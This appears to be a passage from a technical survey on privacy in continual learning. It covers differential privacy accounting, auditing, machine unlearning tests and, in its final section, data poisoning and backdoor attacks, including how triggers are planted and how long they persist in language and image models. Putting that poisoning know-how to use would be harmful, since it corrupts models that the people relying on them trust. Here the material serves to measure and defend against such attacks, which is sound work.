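For long sequences of releases, arranging the noise better can help more than better accounting. Suppose the clinic wants to publish a running total of messages about flu every day. It could add noise to each day's count and sum the noisy counts. Each message affects only one count, but the noise accumulates. After 365 days, the noise in the total is typically about 19 (√365) times as large as the noise in one day's count.

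Tree aggregation instead adds noise to the totals for blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 days and so on. Over eight days, a message from day 3 is in four blocks: day 3, days 3–4, days 1–4 and days 1–8. To publish the total after seven days, the clinic adds three noisy totals (days 1–4, days 5–6 and day 7) instead of seven daily ones.

Over a year, each message is in at most nine blocks, and no running total needs more than eight. Because a message can affect nine numbers instead of one, each number needs three times as much Gaussian noise for the same privacy guarantee. A running total that adds eight blocks therefore has $3\sqrt{8}$, or about 8.5, times the noise of a single day's count, compared with 19 times for the simple method. After ten years, the figures are about 11.5 and 60. The noise grows more slowly with blocks because doubling the length of the stream adds only one more block size.

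The method also works for training, because in plain gradient descent the weights depend on the running sum of the gradients. Kairouz and colleagues developed this into a training method in 2021. It suits data that a model must process in order of arrival, because it does not rely on random batches. However, a replayed message enters the sum again each time, so replaying it still adds to the privacy loss.

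The tree method for counting probably can't be improved much. *An Exposition of GPT Astra's Proof of Lower Bound on DP Continual Counting* (2026) explains an AI-generated proof of a lower bound on the error of private counting, and cites a proof by Bairaktari and Larsen that the tree method is optimal under (ε, δ)-differential privacy.

Streams also complicate the definition of neighbours. Two streams usually count as neighbours if they differ at one time step. But if the clinic fills batches of 50 in order of arrival, an extra message on 3 March pushes the last message of each batch into the next, so one patient's decision to write changes every later batch. Chan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning With Participation Privacy*, study streams that differ by one such insertion or deletion, and find that the standard analyses do not directly apply to them. *Edit-Neighboring Data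 Streams and Privacy under Continual Observation* (2026) deals with the same kind of stream. The clinic can avoid the problem by assigning each message to batches independently of the others, so that removing one leaves the rest in place.

### Private continual learning with a replay buffer

Desai, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning with Differential Privacy*, made a replay method private. They started from A-GEM, a faster version of Gradient Episodic Memory that compares the gradient $g$ from new data with a single gradient $r$ from the buffer. If the two conflict, it replaces $g$ with a version that leaves out the part pointing against $r$:

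$$g-\frac{\langle g, r\rangle}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\,r$$

The private version first clips both gradients and adds noise to them. The correction then causes no further privacy loss because it is post-processing, meaning it uses only values that already contain noise.

The definition of neighbours is the weak point. Desai and colleagues pool the data from all tasks, and likewise the buffers, and treat two histories as neighbours if each pool differs by one record. Tobaben and colleagues object that pooling hides which task changed. If the clinic swapped its March and April messages, the pool would stay the same, so the two histories would count as neighbours even though both months' training data had changed completely. The privacy accounting adds up results from each task, so it does not strictly match the definition.

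Adding up the losses also leaves very little ε for each task. In *Lifelong DP*, Lai, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on 20 versions of a digit recognition task, each with the pixels scrambled differently. With a total ε of 0.5, average accuracy was 10.43%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

Their own method reached 47.73%, although a non-private version of A-GEM scored about 23 points higher. It aims to keep ε fixed however many tasks arrive. It treats two datasets as neighbours if they differ by at most one record in each task and one record in each task's part of the buffer. The method adds noise once, to the inputs and to the formula for the loss, instead of at every training step. It divides the data into fixed batches that don't overlap and puts whole batches in the buffer. Later training reuses the same noisy quantities, so according to the paper's analysis,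 replay adds no further privacy loss. On activity data from the phones of 116 people, the method had an accuracy of 61.26% at ε = 0.2, compared with 62.27% without privacy.

The proof assumes that each record belongs to exactly one task's dataset, so the fixed ε does not protect the whole history of a patient who writes every month. The buffer is also vulnerable, because the method adds the same draw of noise to every record in a batch. Someone who opened the buffer and already knew one record could subtract it from its noisy copy to find the noise, then remove that noise from the rest of the batch. Tobaben and colleagues classify this buffer as unprotected.

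### Private continual learning without a buffer

Tobaben and colleagues keep no examples from earlier tasks. They define neighbours as two sequences of datasets that differ in only one record in one task. Both of their methods start from an image model pretrained on public data.

One method leaves that model frozen and uses it to turn each image into a feature vector, which it scales to a fixed length. It sums the vectors for each class, adds Gaussian noise, and assigns a new image to the class whose noisy sum is closest in direction to the image's own vector. The other method trains a separate add-on module for each task with DP-SGD and predicts the class with the highest score from any module. The table shows average accuracy after ten tasks, with δ = $10^{-5}$.

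| Dataset and method | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, feature totals | 72.8% | 78.9% | 79.0% |
| CIFAR-100, separate modules | 79.8% | 85.3% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-R, feature totals | 13.0% | 46.2% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet-R, separate modules | 33.2% | 64.9% | 74.3% |

CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and privacy reduced the accuracy of the feature totals only slightly. The non-private modules did badly on CIFAR-100 because some gave overconfident predictions for classes absent from their training data, and their results varied widely between runs. ImageNet-R has between 41 and 334 images per class, many of them drawings and cartoons unlike the pretraining images, and accuracy fell sharply at ε = 1. Part of this loss comes from learning in stages rather than from the noise, since private training on all of ImageNet-R at once reached 56.6% at ε = 1, compared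 with 33.2% for the separate modules.

These results assume that each record appears in one task. Tobaben and colleagues say that their definition also works with other composition rules when people appear in several tasks, but ε then grows. If the clinic kept separate modules, it could also have too few examples of each subject in each month. When the researchers spread half of the CIFAR-100 classes evenly across all the tasks, the modules' accuracy at ε = 1 fell to around 50%, even with a fixed list of classes, while the feature totals stayed at about 73% with the same kind of list.

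Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) found in *Stable-Plastic Subspace Construction for Differentially Private Continual LoRA* that privacy noise can also make forgetting worse. They trained an image model on 20 tasks in sequence with LoRA. At ε = 3, the model learned each early task about as well as a model trained without noise. But after 15 more tasks, its accuracy on the first five had fallen to 44.20%, compared with 51.17% without noise. A clinic that tested its private model only on the latest month's messages would not detect this drop.

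Part of the damage comes from LoRA's use of a product, $BA$, for each change to the weights. If both factors contain noise, the error is

$$(B+\xi_B)(A+\xi_A)-BA=B\xi_A+\xi_BA+\xi_B\xi_A$$

where $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the noise in each factor. If $A$ stays fixed during a task, only $\xi_BA$ remains. Liu and colleagues choose half of the fixed directions from earlier private updates and half from the public pretrained weights, so the choice uses no additional private information. They then shrink new changes along directions that earlier tasks used heavily. If the earlier changes along a direction have three times the strength of the new one, the method keeps about a quarter of the new change.

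On ImageNet-R with 20 tasks and ε = 1, training both factors gave 3.26% accuracy, fixing $A$ gave 34.45%, and the full method gave 48.69%. The proof again assumes that each record belongs to exactly one task and that the pretrained weights are public.

### Protecting single words

The method by Zhan and colleagues, which scores the sensitivity of each token, has the smallest unit of all. Two inputs are neighbours if they differ in one token. The method adds Gaussian noise to the list of numbers that represents each token, with an ε that depends on the score:

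$$\varepsilon_i=1+9\,(1-\text{Score}_i)^2$$

A surname with a score of 0.99 has an ε of about 1, while a predictable word with a score of 0.1 has an ε of 8.3. Accuracy was better than with uniform noise because most words receive little noise.

But patients care about what a whole message reveals. Adding up the ε of each word gives a total of 166 for a message of 20 predictable words, and predictable words can still reveal something private, as in "I am pregnant". The standard proof of the formula that sets the amount of noise also covers only values of ε below 1, while the method uses the formula for values up to 10. The clinic could use this method to reduce the memorisation of names, but not to claim that it protects messages or patients.

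### The list of classes

A model can leak information even if all its weights are differentially private. Suppose no patient had written to a clinic about HIV treatment until one did in April. If the clinic's software then adds "HIV treatment" to the list of subjects the model can choose from, partners learn from the new entry alone that somebody wrote about it.

Tobaben and colleagues prove that releasing a list taken from the data cannot satisfy differential privacy for any δ below 1. If only one message is about a subject, that subject is certain to be on the list when the message is included and cannot be on it when the message is removed. The definition therefore requires $1\le e^{\varepsilon}\times 0+\delta$, which no finite ε can satisfy. They found the same leak in four earlier continual learning methods, including those by Desai and colleagues and by Lai and colleagues. Releasing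 a version only in months with new data leaks information similarly.

One remedy is to choose the list in advance from a public source, such as the International Classification of Diseases. The clinic then puts messages that fit no entry into a broader category or leaves them out. Unused entries did little harm to accuracy in most of the tests, even when the list was 1,000 times longer than necessary.

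The alternative is to count the messages on each subject, add noise to the count and publish the subject only if the result exceeds a threshold. This usually leaves out rare subjects. At ε = 1 and δ = $10^{-7}$, a class with fewer than 13 examples has at least a 99% chance of being left out. A public list is clearly better for the clinic. If the clinic used a tenth of its monthly ε of 0.5 to choose subjects by noisy counts, with δ = $10^{-6}$, the threshold would be 203, so a subject would need about 200 of the month's 2,000 messages to have an even chance of inclusion.

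### Auditing a claimed ε

A differential privacy guarantee is proved for an algorithm, so it may not hold if the code implements that algorithm incorrectly. A programmer might clip the batch's total gradient instead of each message's gradient, or forget to add noise to replayed messages, and the software would still report an ε of 0.5. An audit tests the finished model by attacking it.

The limit on membership inference also works in reverse. An attack with a given true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) implies that

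$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{\text{TPR}-\delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack on the clinic's March update finds 2% of the training messages at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If we ignore δ and sampling error, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0. If ε were 0.5, no attack could find more than about 0.17% of the messages at the same false positive rate.

Sampling error weakens the conclusion but does not overturn it. With 2,000 training messages and 10,000 unused ones, the true positive rate could plausibly be as low as 1.4% and the false positive rate as high as 0.18%. Those rates would still imply an ε of about 2.0, four times the claimed value. Including a δ of $10^{-5}$ makes almost no difference to this estimate.

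The audit has to use test messages that enter as many updates as the privacy claim assumes. An implied ε of 3 contradicts a limit of 0.5 for messages used in one update, but is consistent with a limit of 6 for messages used in 12. To test the one-update limit, the clinic should use messages that enter a single update and never go into the replay buffer. It should audit replayed messages separately.

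An audit can show that a claimed ε is too low, but it can't confirm that the claim is correct. A weak attack may find nothing even when the software adds no noise. The number of test records also limits what an audit can detect. Even if an attack identified every training message and wrongly flagged none of 10,000 messages left out of training, the auditor could conclude only that ε was at least about 8.

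Early audits trained hundreds or thousands of models, with and without a chosen record. In 2023, Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed how to do it with one training run. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After training, an attack guesses the result of the tosses, and may skip canaries it is unsure about. If δ is zero, each guess has at most this chance of being right:

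$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

At ε = 0.5, an attack's guesses should be right at most 62% of the time on average. Suppose the clinic's attack gets 80 of 100 guesses right. A 62% success rate would very rarely produce that result by chance, and the implied ε is at least about 0.9. The clinic could therefore reject the claim that ε = 0.5 after running one monthly update on a test copy. However, a single run often gives a much lower figure than the true ε, so passing such an audit is only mildly reassuring.

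### Judging claims and large values of ε

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published guidelines on evaluating differential privacy claims in 2025, as Special Publication 800-226. The guidelines arrange the questions in a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. The middle covers threats to the guarantee, such as flaws in the algorithm or software, and the bottom covers matters such as security and data collection. Each level depends on the ones beneath it. For example, an ε of 0.5 for the clinic's weights does not protect the 500 messages in the replay buffer if a partner's technician can open the file.

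A partner that receives the clinic's claim should ask for the unit, δ, the number of releases it covers and the accounting method, and should ask what the account leaves out. Tobaben and colleagues, for example, follow common practice and do not count the privacy loss from choosing training settings such as the learning rate. That is acceptable when comparing methods, but a clinic that tuned its settings on patients' messages would have to include that loss or tune on other data.

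Critics object that published values of ε are often so large that they guarantee very little, and mathematically they are correct. At a false positive rate of 1%, the limit on the true positive rate reaches 100% once ε exceeds about 4.6. The clinic's ε limit of 6 for a message used in 12 updates therefore does not restrict the true positive rate at that false positive rate, although the exact accounting described above might lower the ε limit to a useful level.

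The noise can still have an effect when the guarantee is weak. The guarantee covers the worst possible dataset and an attacker who knows every other record, and real attackers usually know much less. In Carlini's canary experiments, private training reduced exposure from 31 bits to about 3, even with so little noise that ε was around a billion. Clipping alone stops a single record from having a large influence.

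However, that benefit was measured in experiments, and a stronger attack could reduce it. If the clinic can keep the limit for each patient below 0.69, the theorem alone shows that the model meets the 2% rule. If the clinic can only get the limit down to 6 or 8, it should still add the noise, but it should base its claim to partners on the membership and canary tests and repeat them for every version.

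## Checking that deleted knowledge is gone and stays gone

Suppose a patient asks the clinic in late September to delete everything she has written. She sent one message in March, one in April and one in June, and the March message is still in the replay buffer. The clinic can delete the text in minutes, but every version of the model since March has learned from it. The clinic needs unlearning, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

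### The standard, and why continual learning makes it hard to meet

Özdenizci, Rueckert and Legenstein (2025), in *Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning*, write the standard as an equation for a model that has learned $t$ tasks and must delete task $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{U}(\theta^t,\tau)=_p\mathcal{L}(\theta^0,\,D^{\le t}\setminus D^{\tau})$$

The left side is the model after deletion, and the right side is a model trained from the initial weights $\theta^0$ on everything except the deleted task. The symbol $=_p$ means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Training involves random choices, so retraining twice gives two different models. The model after deletion therefore doesn't have to match any particular retrained model, but nobody should be able to tell by examining it whether it came from deletion or retraining.

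Exact unlearning meets this standard by construction. The simplest method is to retrain without the deleted data. In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues described a method that takes less computation, in which the developer trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those that used the deleted record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights instead. It also takes less computation than full retraining, but the developer has to test how close the result is to a retrained model.

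Some approximate methods limit how far the result can differ from retraining, using an (ε, δ) bound like that of differential privacy. *The Forgetting-Retention Dilemma* (2026) extends this to continual learning by adding noise to the published model. The next round of training starts from an internal copy without the noise, so the developer has to protect that copy too.

Continual learning makes both kinds of unlearning harder. Retraining needs the old data, which the developer may no longer have, and each version builds on the one before. To delete the patient's messages exactly, the clinic would have to go back to the February version and rerun the seven updates from March to September, which would require the other 14,000 or so messages from those months. It would also have to reselect the messages in the replay buffer, because her March message took a place that might have gone to another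 patient's message.

Deletion requests also accumulate, and a later deletion must not undo an earlier one. *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization* (2026) requires the final model to match one retrained without any of the deleted records, even though the developer discards each record after handling its request.

### Deleting a whole task exactly

Özdenizci and colleagues' method, Privacy-Aware Lifelong Learning (PALL), keeps track of which weights each task has trained:

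1. When a new task arrives, PALL learns an importance score for every weight and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer, for example 5% of them. The task can use weights from earlier tasks but cannot change them.
2. After training, PALL freezes the task's weights and saves a list of the weights it uses. It gives all unused weights new random values, so that they keep no trace of the task. It also saves a few examples, along with the model's outputs for them.
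3. To delete a task, PALL gives the weights trained on that task new random values, then deletes the task's list and saved examples.
4. If later tasks borrowed any of those weights, PALL briefly retrains the borrowed ones on the later tasks' saved examples. In the experiments, this affected only 1% to 4% of the weights.

One experiment split TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, into 20 tasks of ten classes each and made three deletions at random points. The table compares PALL with a separate model for each task and with two adapted continual learning methods. DER++ replays old examples and, when asked to delete a task, trains the model to guess evenly on it. Winning Subnetworks, like PALL, gives each task a list of weights, but it deletes only the list.

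| Method | Accuracy on remaining tasks | Average drop after learning a task | Average drop after a deletion | Accuracy on deleted tasks | Maximum model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 61.7% | 0 | 0 | Chance (10%) | 412.6 MB |
| PALL | 62.1% | 0 | 0.6 points | Chance (10%) | 34.4 MB |
| DER++ | 46.5% | 3.8 points | 0.4 points | 34.7% | 20.6 MB |
| Winning Subnetworks | 63.7% | 0 | 0 | 15.2% | 34.4 MB |

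PALL was about as accurate as separate models at a twelfth of the size, not counting its buffer of up to 1,000 images. On CIFAR-100 with ten tasks, it reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for separate models, and each deletion lowered accuracy on the remaining tasks by 0.4 points.

Özdenizci and colleagues call the deletion exact because the deleted data trained none of the remaining weights, but this is weaker than the equation requires when later tasks have borrowed weights. Suppose task 2 borrowed weights from task 1. Task 2's own weights adapted to the borrowed weights, and the outputs saved with its examples came from a network that included the borrowed weights. Step 4 then trains the new weights to reproduce those outputs. Some indirect influence of task 1 could therefore survive its deletion, a problem that separate models do not have.

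PALL also deletes only whole tasks, and it has to know which task each input belongs to. If the clinic treated each month as a task, it would have to delete about 6,000 messages to remove this patient's three.

### Learning and deleting with the same procedure

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*, can delete classes or individual records from any earlier task, but only approximately. Their method, UG-CLU, combines four elements: learning new data, raising the loss on data to be deleted, preserving performance on everything else, and choosing which weights to change. A deletion works as follows:

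1. Remove the deleted records from the replay buffer.
2. Choose the weights that matter much more to the deleted records than to the remaining data.
3. On a temporary copy of the model, change those weights to raise the loss on the deleted records. Records on which the model still has a low loss count for more.
4. Train the copy on the replay buffer to repair the damage.
5. Move the real model part of the way toward the repaired copy, and repeat from step 3.

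The method learns new data by lowering the loss in step 3 instead of raising it. Without the repair step, raising the loss on one patient's message about chest pain could make the model worse at sorting everyone's messages about chest pain.

The table compares the results with joint training on all the remaining data, shown in brackets. The last column gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a model's predicted probabilities are from those of the ideal retrained model. Zero means they are identical.

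| Deleted data | Final accuracy | Backward transfer | Accuracy on deleted classes | Membership attack success | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three CIFAR-10 classes | 92.3% (96.4%) | −3.1 points | 0% | 0% | 1.02 (0.24) |
| TinyImageNet classes from several tasks | 76.5% (85.4%) | −13.7 points | 2.4% | 1.0% | 1.59 (0.08) |
| Mislabelled CIFAR-10 images | 82.4% (94.6%) | −1.5 points | Not applicable | Not tested | 1.27 (0.18) |

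On CIFAR-10, both deletion tests gave a perfect result for the three classes, but the model's outputs still differed clearly from those of a retrained model. Deleting the mislabelled images is the closest case to deleting one patient's messages, because the images were individual records scattered through the training data. After deletion, the model still gave 2.2% of them their false labels. Huang and colleagues left out the membership test here because they considered it unstable for random subsets, so the experiment does not directly show whether an attacker could still detect those records.

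The method also needs the records it is deleting and a buffer of 5,000 images, a tenth of CIFAR-10's training set. At the same proportion, the clinic's buffer would hold about 12,400 messages instead of 500.

### What each deletion test can detect

**Accuracy on the deleted data.** Low accuracy on deleted data does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Winning Subnetworks scored 15.2% on deleted TinyImageNet tasks, close to the 10% expected from guessing, although all the weights trained on those tasks were still there. When a single record is deleted, the model should treat it as a model that never saw it would. Such a model would probably still mark the patient's message about chest pain as urgent, because other patients have written similar ones. If the model gets it wrong after deletion, the deletion may have damaged the model, and an attacker could infer from the unusual error that something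 happened to that record.

**Membership inference.** A tester can adapt the likelihood-ratio attack by comparing models trained on a record and then made to unlearn it with models never trained on it. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) found that attacks fitted to each record exposed many records that average-case tests had missed. But passing the test does not prove deletion. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) found that membership attacks fail on some records that are still in the training data, and that those records can become detectable when other people's data are deleted.

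**Extraction.** The tester tries to recover the deleted text, first with the new version alone and then with the old and new versions together, because testing only the new version can miss most of the risk. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* ran this test on the small language model Phi-1.5 after exact unlearning. The success rate was 0.5% with the new version, 7.0% with the old one and 12.0% with both.

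In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model a little more and measures how quickly the deleted knowledge returns. A control model, retrained without the deleted data, should get the same extra training, since any model may learn something about that data from similar material. *UNO* (2025) ran this comparison on image generators. Every unlearned model produced fewer images of the deleted kind than the control did on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces. The models' behaviour just after deletion did not predict this difference.

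*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on harmless data can bring deleted content back, even when no one is attacking the model. *BLUR* (2025) found a stronger effect when the new data overlapped more with the deleted data. This is a serious problem for the clinic, because its next monthly update will contain messages much like the ones it deleted.

A model can also seem to resist relearning because it no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) tested models after the removal of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. With modest retraining, two models that otherwise still worked regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the deleted material. Others regained little because their general abilities had collapsed. Relearning tests can miss knowledge that remains. In *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025), ordinary fine-tuning failed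 to restore accuracy on the deleted images, but the images still formed clusters in the model's internal features, and a different attack could use those clusters.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) proved that, for ordinary networks trained by gradient descent, no test of a model's outputs can show that deleted data are gone. It therefore compares the model's internal layers with those of retrained models. In one experiment, editing a single layer almost stopped a planted trigger from working, but the trigger remained in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten training steps.

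### A perfect score with exposed records

Some researchers summarise membership tests in a single number. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use

$$\text{Privacy score}=1-2\,|\text{AUC}-0.5|$$

Here the AUC is the chance that a deleted record scores higher than a control, so an AUC of 0.5 gives the best privacy score, 1. The privacy score also falls when the AUC is below 0.5, because deletion that pushes records' scores too far down leaves a trace. Kwon and colleagues deleted a tenth of the fine-tuning data from a small Llama model and combined the scores from four attacks. The results ranged from 0.06 for the worst deletion method to 0.95 for the best.

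Suppose the clinic deletes 1,000 messages and compares them with 1,000 that it never used. Twenty of the deleted messages get higher attack scores than every unused message. Each of the other 980 scores slightly too low, and beats a random unused message 49% of the time. The AUC is then

$$0.02\times 1+0.98\times 0.49\approx 0.50$$

The privacy score is almost exactly 1, yet an attacker can identify 20 deleted messages without a single false alarm.

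In an even worse case, half of the deleted messages score above all the unused ones and half score below them. The AUC is again 0.5, but an attacker who flags every score outside the range of the unused messages would find all 1,000 deleted messages. The clinic should report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate alongside the privacy score, and look for unusually low scores as well as high ones.

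### How deletion itself leaks information

An attacker who has the model versions from before and after a deletion can learn which records the developer deleted, even if the deletion was perfect. *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020) demonstrated this, including when a developer added and deleted records in the same update, so the clinic can't rely on 2,000 new messages to hide a deletion. In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, a fast deletion method for a special type of model matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 requests. Comparing the versions still revealed the deleted records, with an AUC between 0.89 and 0.98.

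*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that sorts records into deleted, retained and never used. It needs only the probabilities that the model gives to the correct label before and after deletion. For example, the probability for a message might fall from 0.98 to 0.70 if the clinic deleted it, stay near 0.98 if the clinic kept it, and stay near 0.70 if the clinic never used it. After full retraining, the attack correctly sorted 92.5% of TinyImageNet images but only 59.3% of CINIC-10 images, compared with about 33% for guessing. The attack generally did better after exact deletion than after approximate deletion, possibly because approximate methods leave some of the records' influence in place and so change the probabilities less.

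Deletion can also expose people who never asked for their data to be deleted. An existing membership attack identified 72.3% of the retained TinyImageNet images as training data before other images were deleted and 83.4% afterwards, even though the developer had retrained the model from scratch. (Another table in the same paper gives 86.4% for the second figure.) These are only true positive rates, so part of the increase could come from the attack flagging more images of every kind. But *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) also found that access to both versions of the model put the remaining records at greater risk. *The Privacy Onion Effect* suggests that an attacker could choose which of their own records to have deleted to expose a particular person.

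Fu and colleagues tested three defences: releasing only labels, differential privacy, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout gave the best balance between privacy and accuracy. Releasing only labels would not help the clinic, because its partners have the model files.

### A deletion test for one patient

If the clinic still has the other patients' messages and may lawfully use them, it should rerun the seven updates, starting from the February version. Each update trains on 2,500 messages, so one pass through all seven covers 17,500, far fewer than the 100,000 in the original training. An approximate method makes little sense here, because testing it properly would require a retrained model as a control, and the clinic could release that model instead.

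If the old messages are gone, the clinic has to use an approximate deletion method. It can't judge that method from one patient, so it should first test it on 200 invented patients, using an adapted version of the coin-toss audit for differential privacy. The clinic tosses a coin for each invented patient and trains a test copy of the model on the roughly 100 that the tosses select. It then uses the method to delete those patients and runs an attack that guesses the result of every toss. Random guessing would get between 86 and 114 right about 95% of the time, so a result of 130 would show that the deletion had left traces.

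The clinic should also check the attack's 20 most confident guesses separately, because a few exposed patients could go unnoticed in the total. If 15 or more of those guesses are right, chance is an unlikely explanation, since random guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. The clinic then trains the test copy on ordinary messages for a few dozen steps and repeats the attack. The invented patients that the copy was never trained on serve as the control.

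For the real patient, the clinic checks every store:

| Store | Action | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer, backups, logs and saved training files | Delete her three messages and any copies | A search for her name, phone number and wording finds nothing |
| Weights | Rerun the updates from February, or use the tested approximate method | The training log shows no message from her in the rerun, or the method passed the test on invented patients |
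| The clinic's seven versions from March to September | Delete them or lock them away from further use | Nobody can load them for training or release |
| Partners' copies of those versions | Send the new version and ask partners to delete the old ones | Each partner confirms in writing, and the clinic records any that do not |
| Other patients' data in the new version | None | Membership and canary tests show no increase in leakage |

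The partners' copies are the weakest point. A partner that secretly keeps the September version can compare it with the new one and may be able to tell that the patient asked for deletion. Any model a partner has trained on the clinic's model needs a separate test.

The clinic has to repeat the checks after every later update. *Robust Continual Unlearning against Knowledge Erosion and Forgetting Reversal* (2026) describes how records deleted in one round can become recognisable again in later rounds, while performance on the remaining data gets worse. Later training on similar messages can also make deleted records recognisable again. Once the clinic has erased the patient's messages, it can no longer test for them directly, so it should keep the invented patients' messages and run the attack on each new version of the test copy.

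After an exact rerun, the weights contain nothing from her messages that later training could revive. But new messages could still add information about her, for instance if her husband writes to the clinic about her. The clinic should search each month's batch for her name before training, which means keeping her name on a list.

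## Measuring resistance to poisoned data and backdoors

Anyone who can write to the clinic can try to corrupt the model by sending messages that end up in its training data. The clinic needs to remove these messages even though no patient asks it to. Replay and other methods that prevent forgetting may preserve what the attacker planted.

### Measures of an attack

Some attackers want the model to fail at an old task. Others want a backdoor, so that it mislabels only messages containing a trigger. Five measures cover both kinds of attack:

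- **Attack success rate** is the share of attempts in which the attack produces the result the attacker wants. For a backdoor, the clinic could add the trigger to urgent messages and count how many the model marks as non-urgent.
- **Clean accuracy** is accuracy on ordinary messages. A successful backdoor may barely change it.
- **Loss on a targeted old task** is the difference in accuracy on that task between a poisoned update and the same update without the poison. Ordinary forgetting took the clinic's accuracy on general sorting from 0.92 to 0.80. If a poisoned third update took it to 0.55, the attack would be responsible for 0.25 of the fall.
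- **Share of the data** is the proportion that the attacker controls. Twenty poisoned messages are 1% of a month's new messages but only 0.016% of the 124,000 messages the model has learned from after a year, so a percentage means little without its denominator.
- **Persistence** is the attack success rate after $k$ further clean updates, meaning updates that contain no poison.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, argue that counting poisoned records is often a poor way to limit an attacker, because one person can pose as many users. Nobody can send a message last month, however, so they add two measures based on time:

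$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1 \qquad\qquad \text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1$$

Here $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last poisoned records, and $t_{\text{end}}$ is when data collection ends. If an attacker sent the clinic poisoned messages in March, April and June, and the latest update used September's messages, the attack has an earliness of seven months and a duration of four.

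### A persistence curve for the clinic

The clinic can measure persistence on a test copy of the model that it never releases. It invents a harmless trigger phrase and adds 20 falsely labelled messages containing it to the March update. It then runs 12 more monthly updates. At each stage, it adds the phrase to 200 urgent messages that the model has never trained on and counts how many the model marks as non-urgent. A control copy that never trained on the 20 messages takes the same test, since any model gets some urgent messages wrong. The results might look like this, with a control rate of 4% throughout:

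| Further updates | Poison used only in March | Poison kept in the replay buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 81% | 94% |
| 3 | 52% | 92% |
| 6 | 24% | 91% |
| 12 | 9% | 90% |

In the middle column, the backdoor loses almost half its strength in three months. In the right-hand column, the model trains on the poison again every month, so the results don't strictly measure persistence. The clinic should plot both curves, since a real attacker's messages could end up in the buffer.

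After 12 updates, the plausible range is about 6% to 14% for the 9% in the middle column and about 2% to 8% for the control's 4%. Because these ranges overlap, the clinic would need more than 200 test messages to tell whether the backdoor was gone.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, define persistence as the later success rate divided by the initial one. After six updates, the clinic's figure would be 24/95, or 25%. This ratio can hide a weak attack. One attack in their study succeeded 53% of the time at first and 54% after clean training, so it counts as fully persistent even though it failed almost half the time. Success rates can also recover. Another attack's success rate fell to 4% after clean training on the original task, then rose to 17% after training on mathematics and programming. The clinic therefore shouldn't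 stop testing as soon as the rate gets low.

Planting a trigger lets the clinic measure how quickly its training removes that kind of backdoor, but this test can't reveal whether the released model contains a different backdoor whose trigger the clinic doesn't know.

### Attacks that make a model forget

Some early poisoning attacks on continual learning were designed to erase old skills. In *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2022) made small changes to the images in the last of five digit recognition tasks to damage only the first task. With elastic weight consolidation, accuracy on the first task fell from 90% to 60%. With synaptic intelligence, a similar method, it fell from 91% to 52%. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed above 93%. Random noise did much less damage to the first task. In a second experiment, which gave each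 task different digits, the attack was less precise and also changed accuracy on other tasks.

The attacker in that study had the data from every task. *BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) assumed an attacker with only the current model and the newest task's data. This attacker used the model to reconstruct rough substitutes for the old images, which worked about as well as the real ones. The table shows results for elastic weight consolidation on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks.

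| Change to the newest task's images | Backward transfer | Accuracy on the newest task |
|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 points | 68.3% |
| Random noise | −12.2 points | 57.5% |
| Attack that tries to preserve accuracy on the newest task | −24.7 points | 42.2% |
| Attack that ignores accuracy on the newest task | −29.1 points | 25.5% |

Even the more careful attack lowered accuracy on the newest task by 26 points, which most developers would notice. A fainter version lowered it by about 10 points and left backward transfer at −9.5. Abbasi and colleagues tested five methods that penalise changes to important weights, but none that use replay.

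Neither attack matches the clinic's situation well. Both altered images by amounts too small to notice, which is harder to do with text. The main experiments also altered all of the newest task's data, whereas a patient controls only a few messages. The attacks are most dangerous when a developer has kept no data for testing old tasks. The clinic can detect this kind of damage by keeping test messages for each task and filling in the accuracy matrix after every update.

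### Backdoors that survive further training

Ordinary backdoors often fade as a model learns new tasks. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2025) planted three known types of backdoor in the first task of an image classifier, and all three failed after two or three more tasks. They then designed two attacks to last. One requires altering the training code that computes the loss on every task. The other requires control over training on only one task.

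They tested the single-task attack with four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch in an image | Six continual learning algorithms, two networks, three datasets | 82% to 95% |
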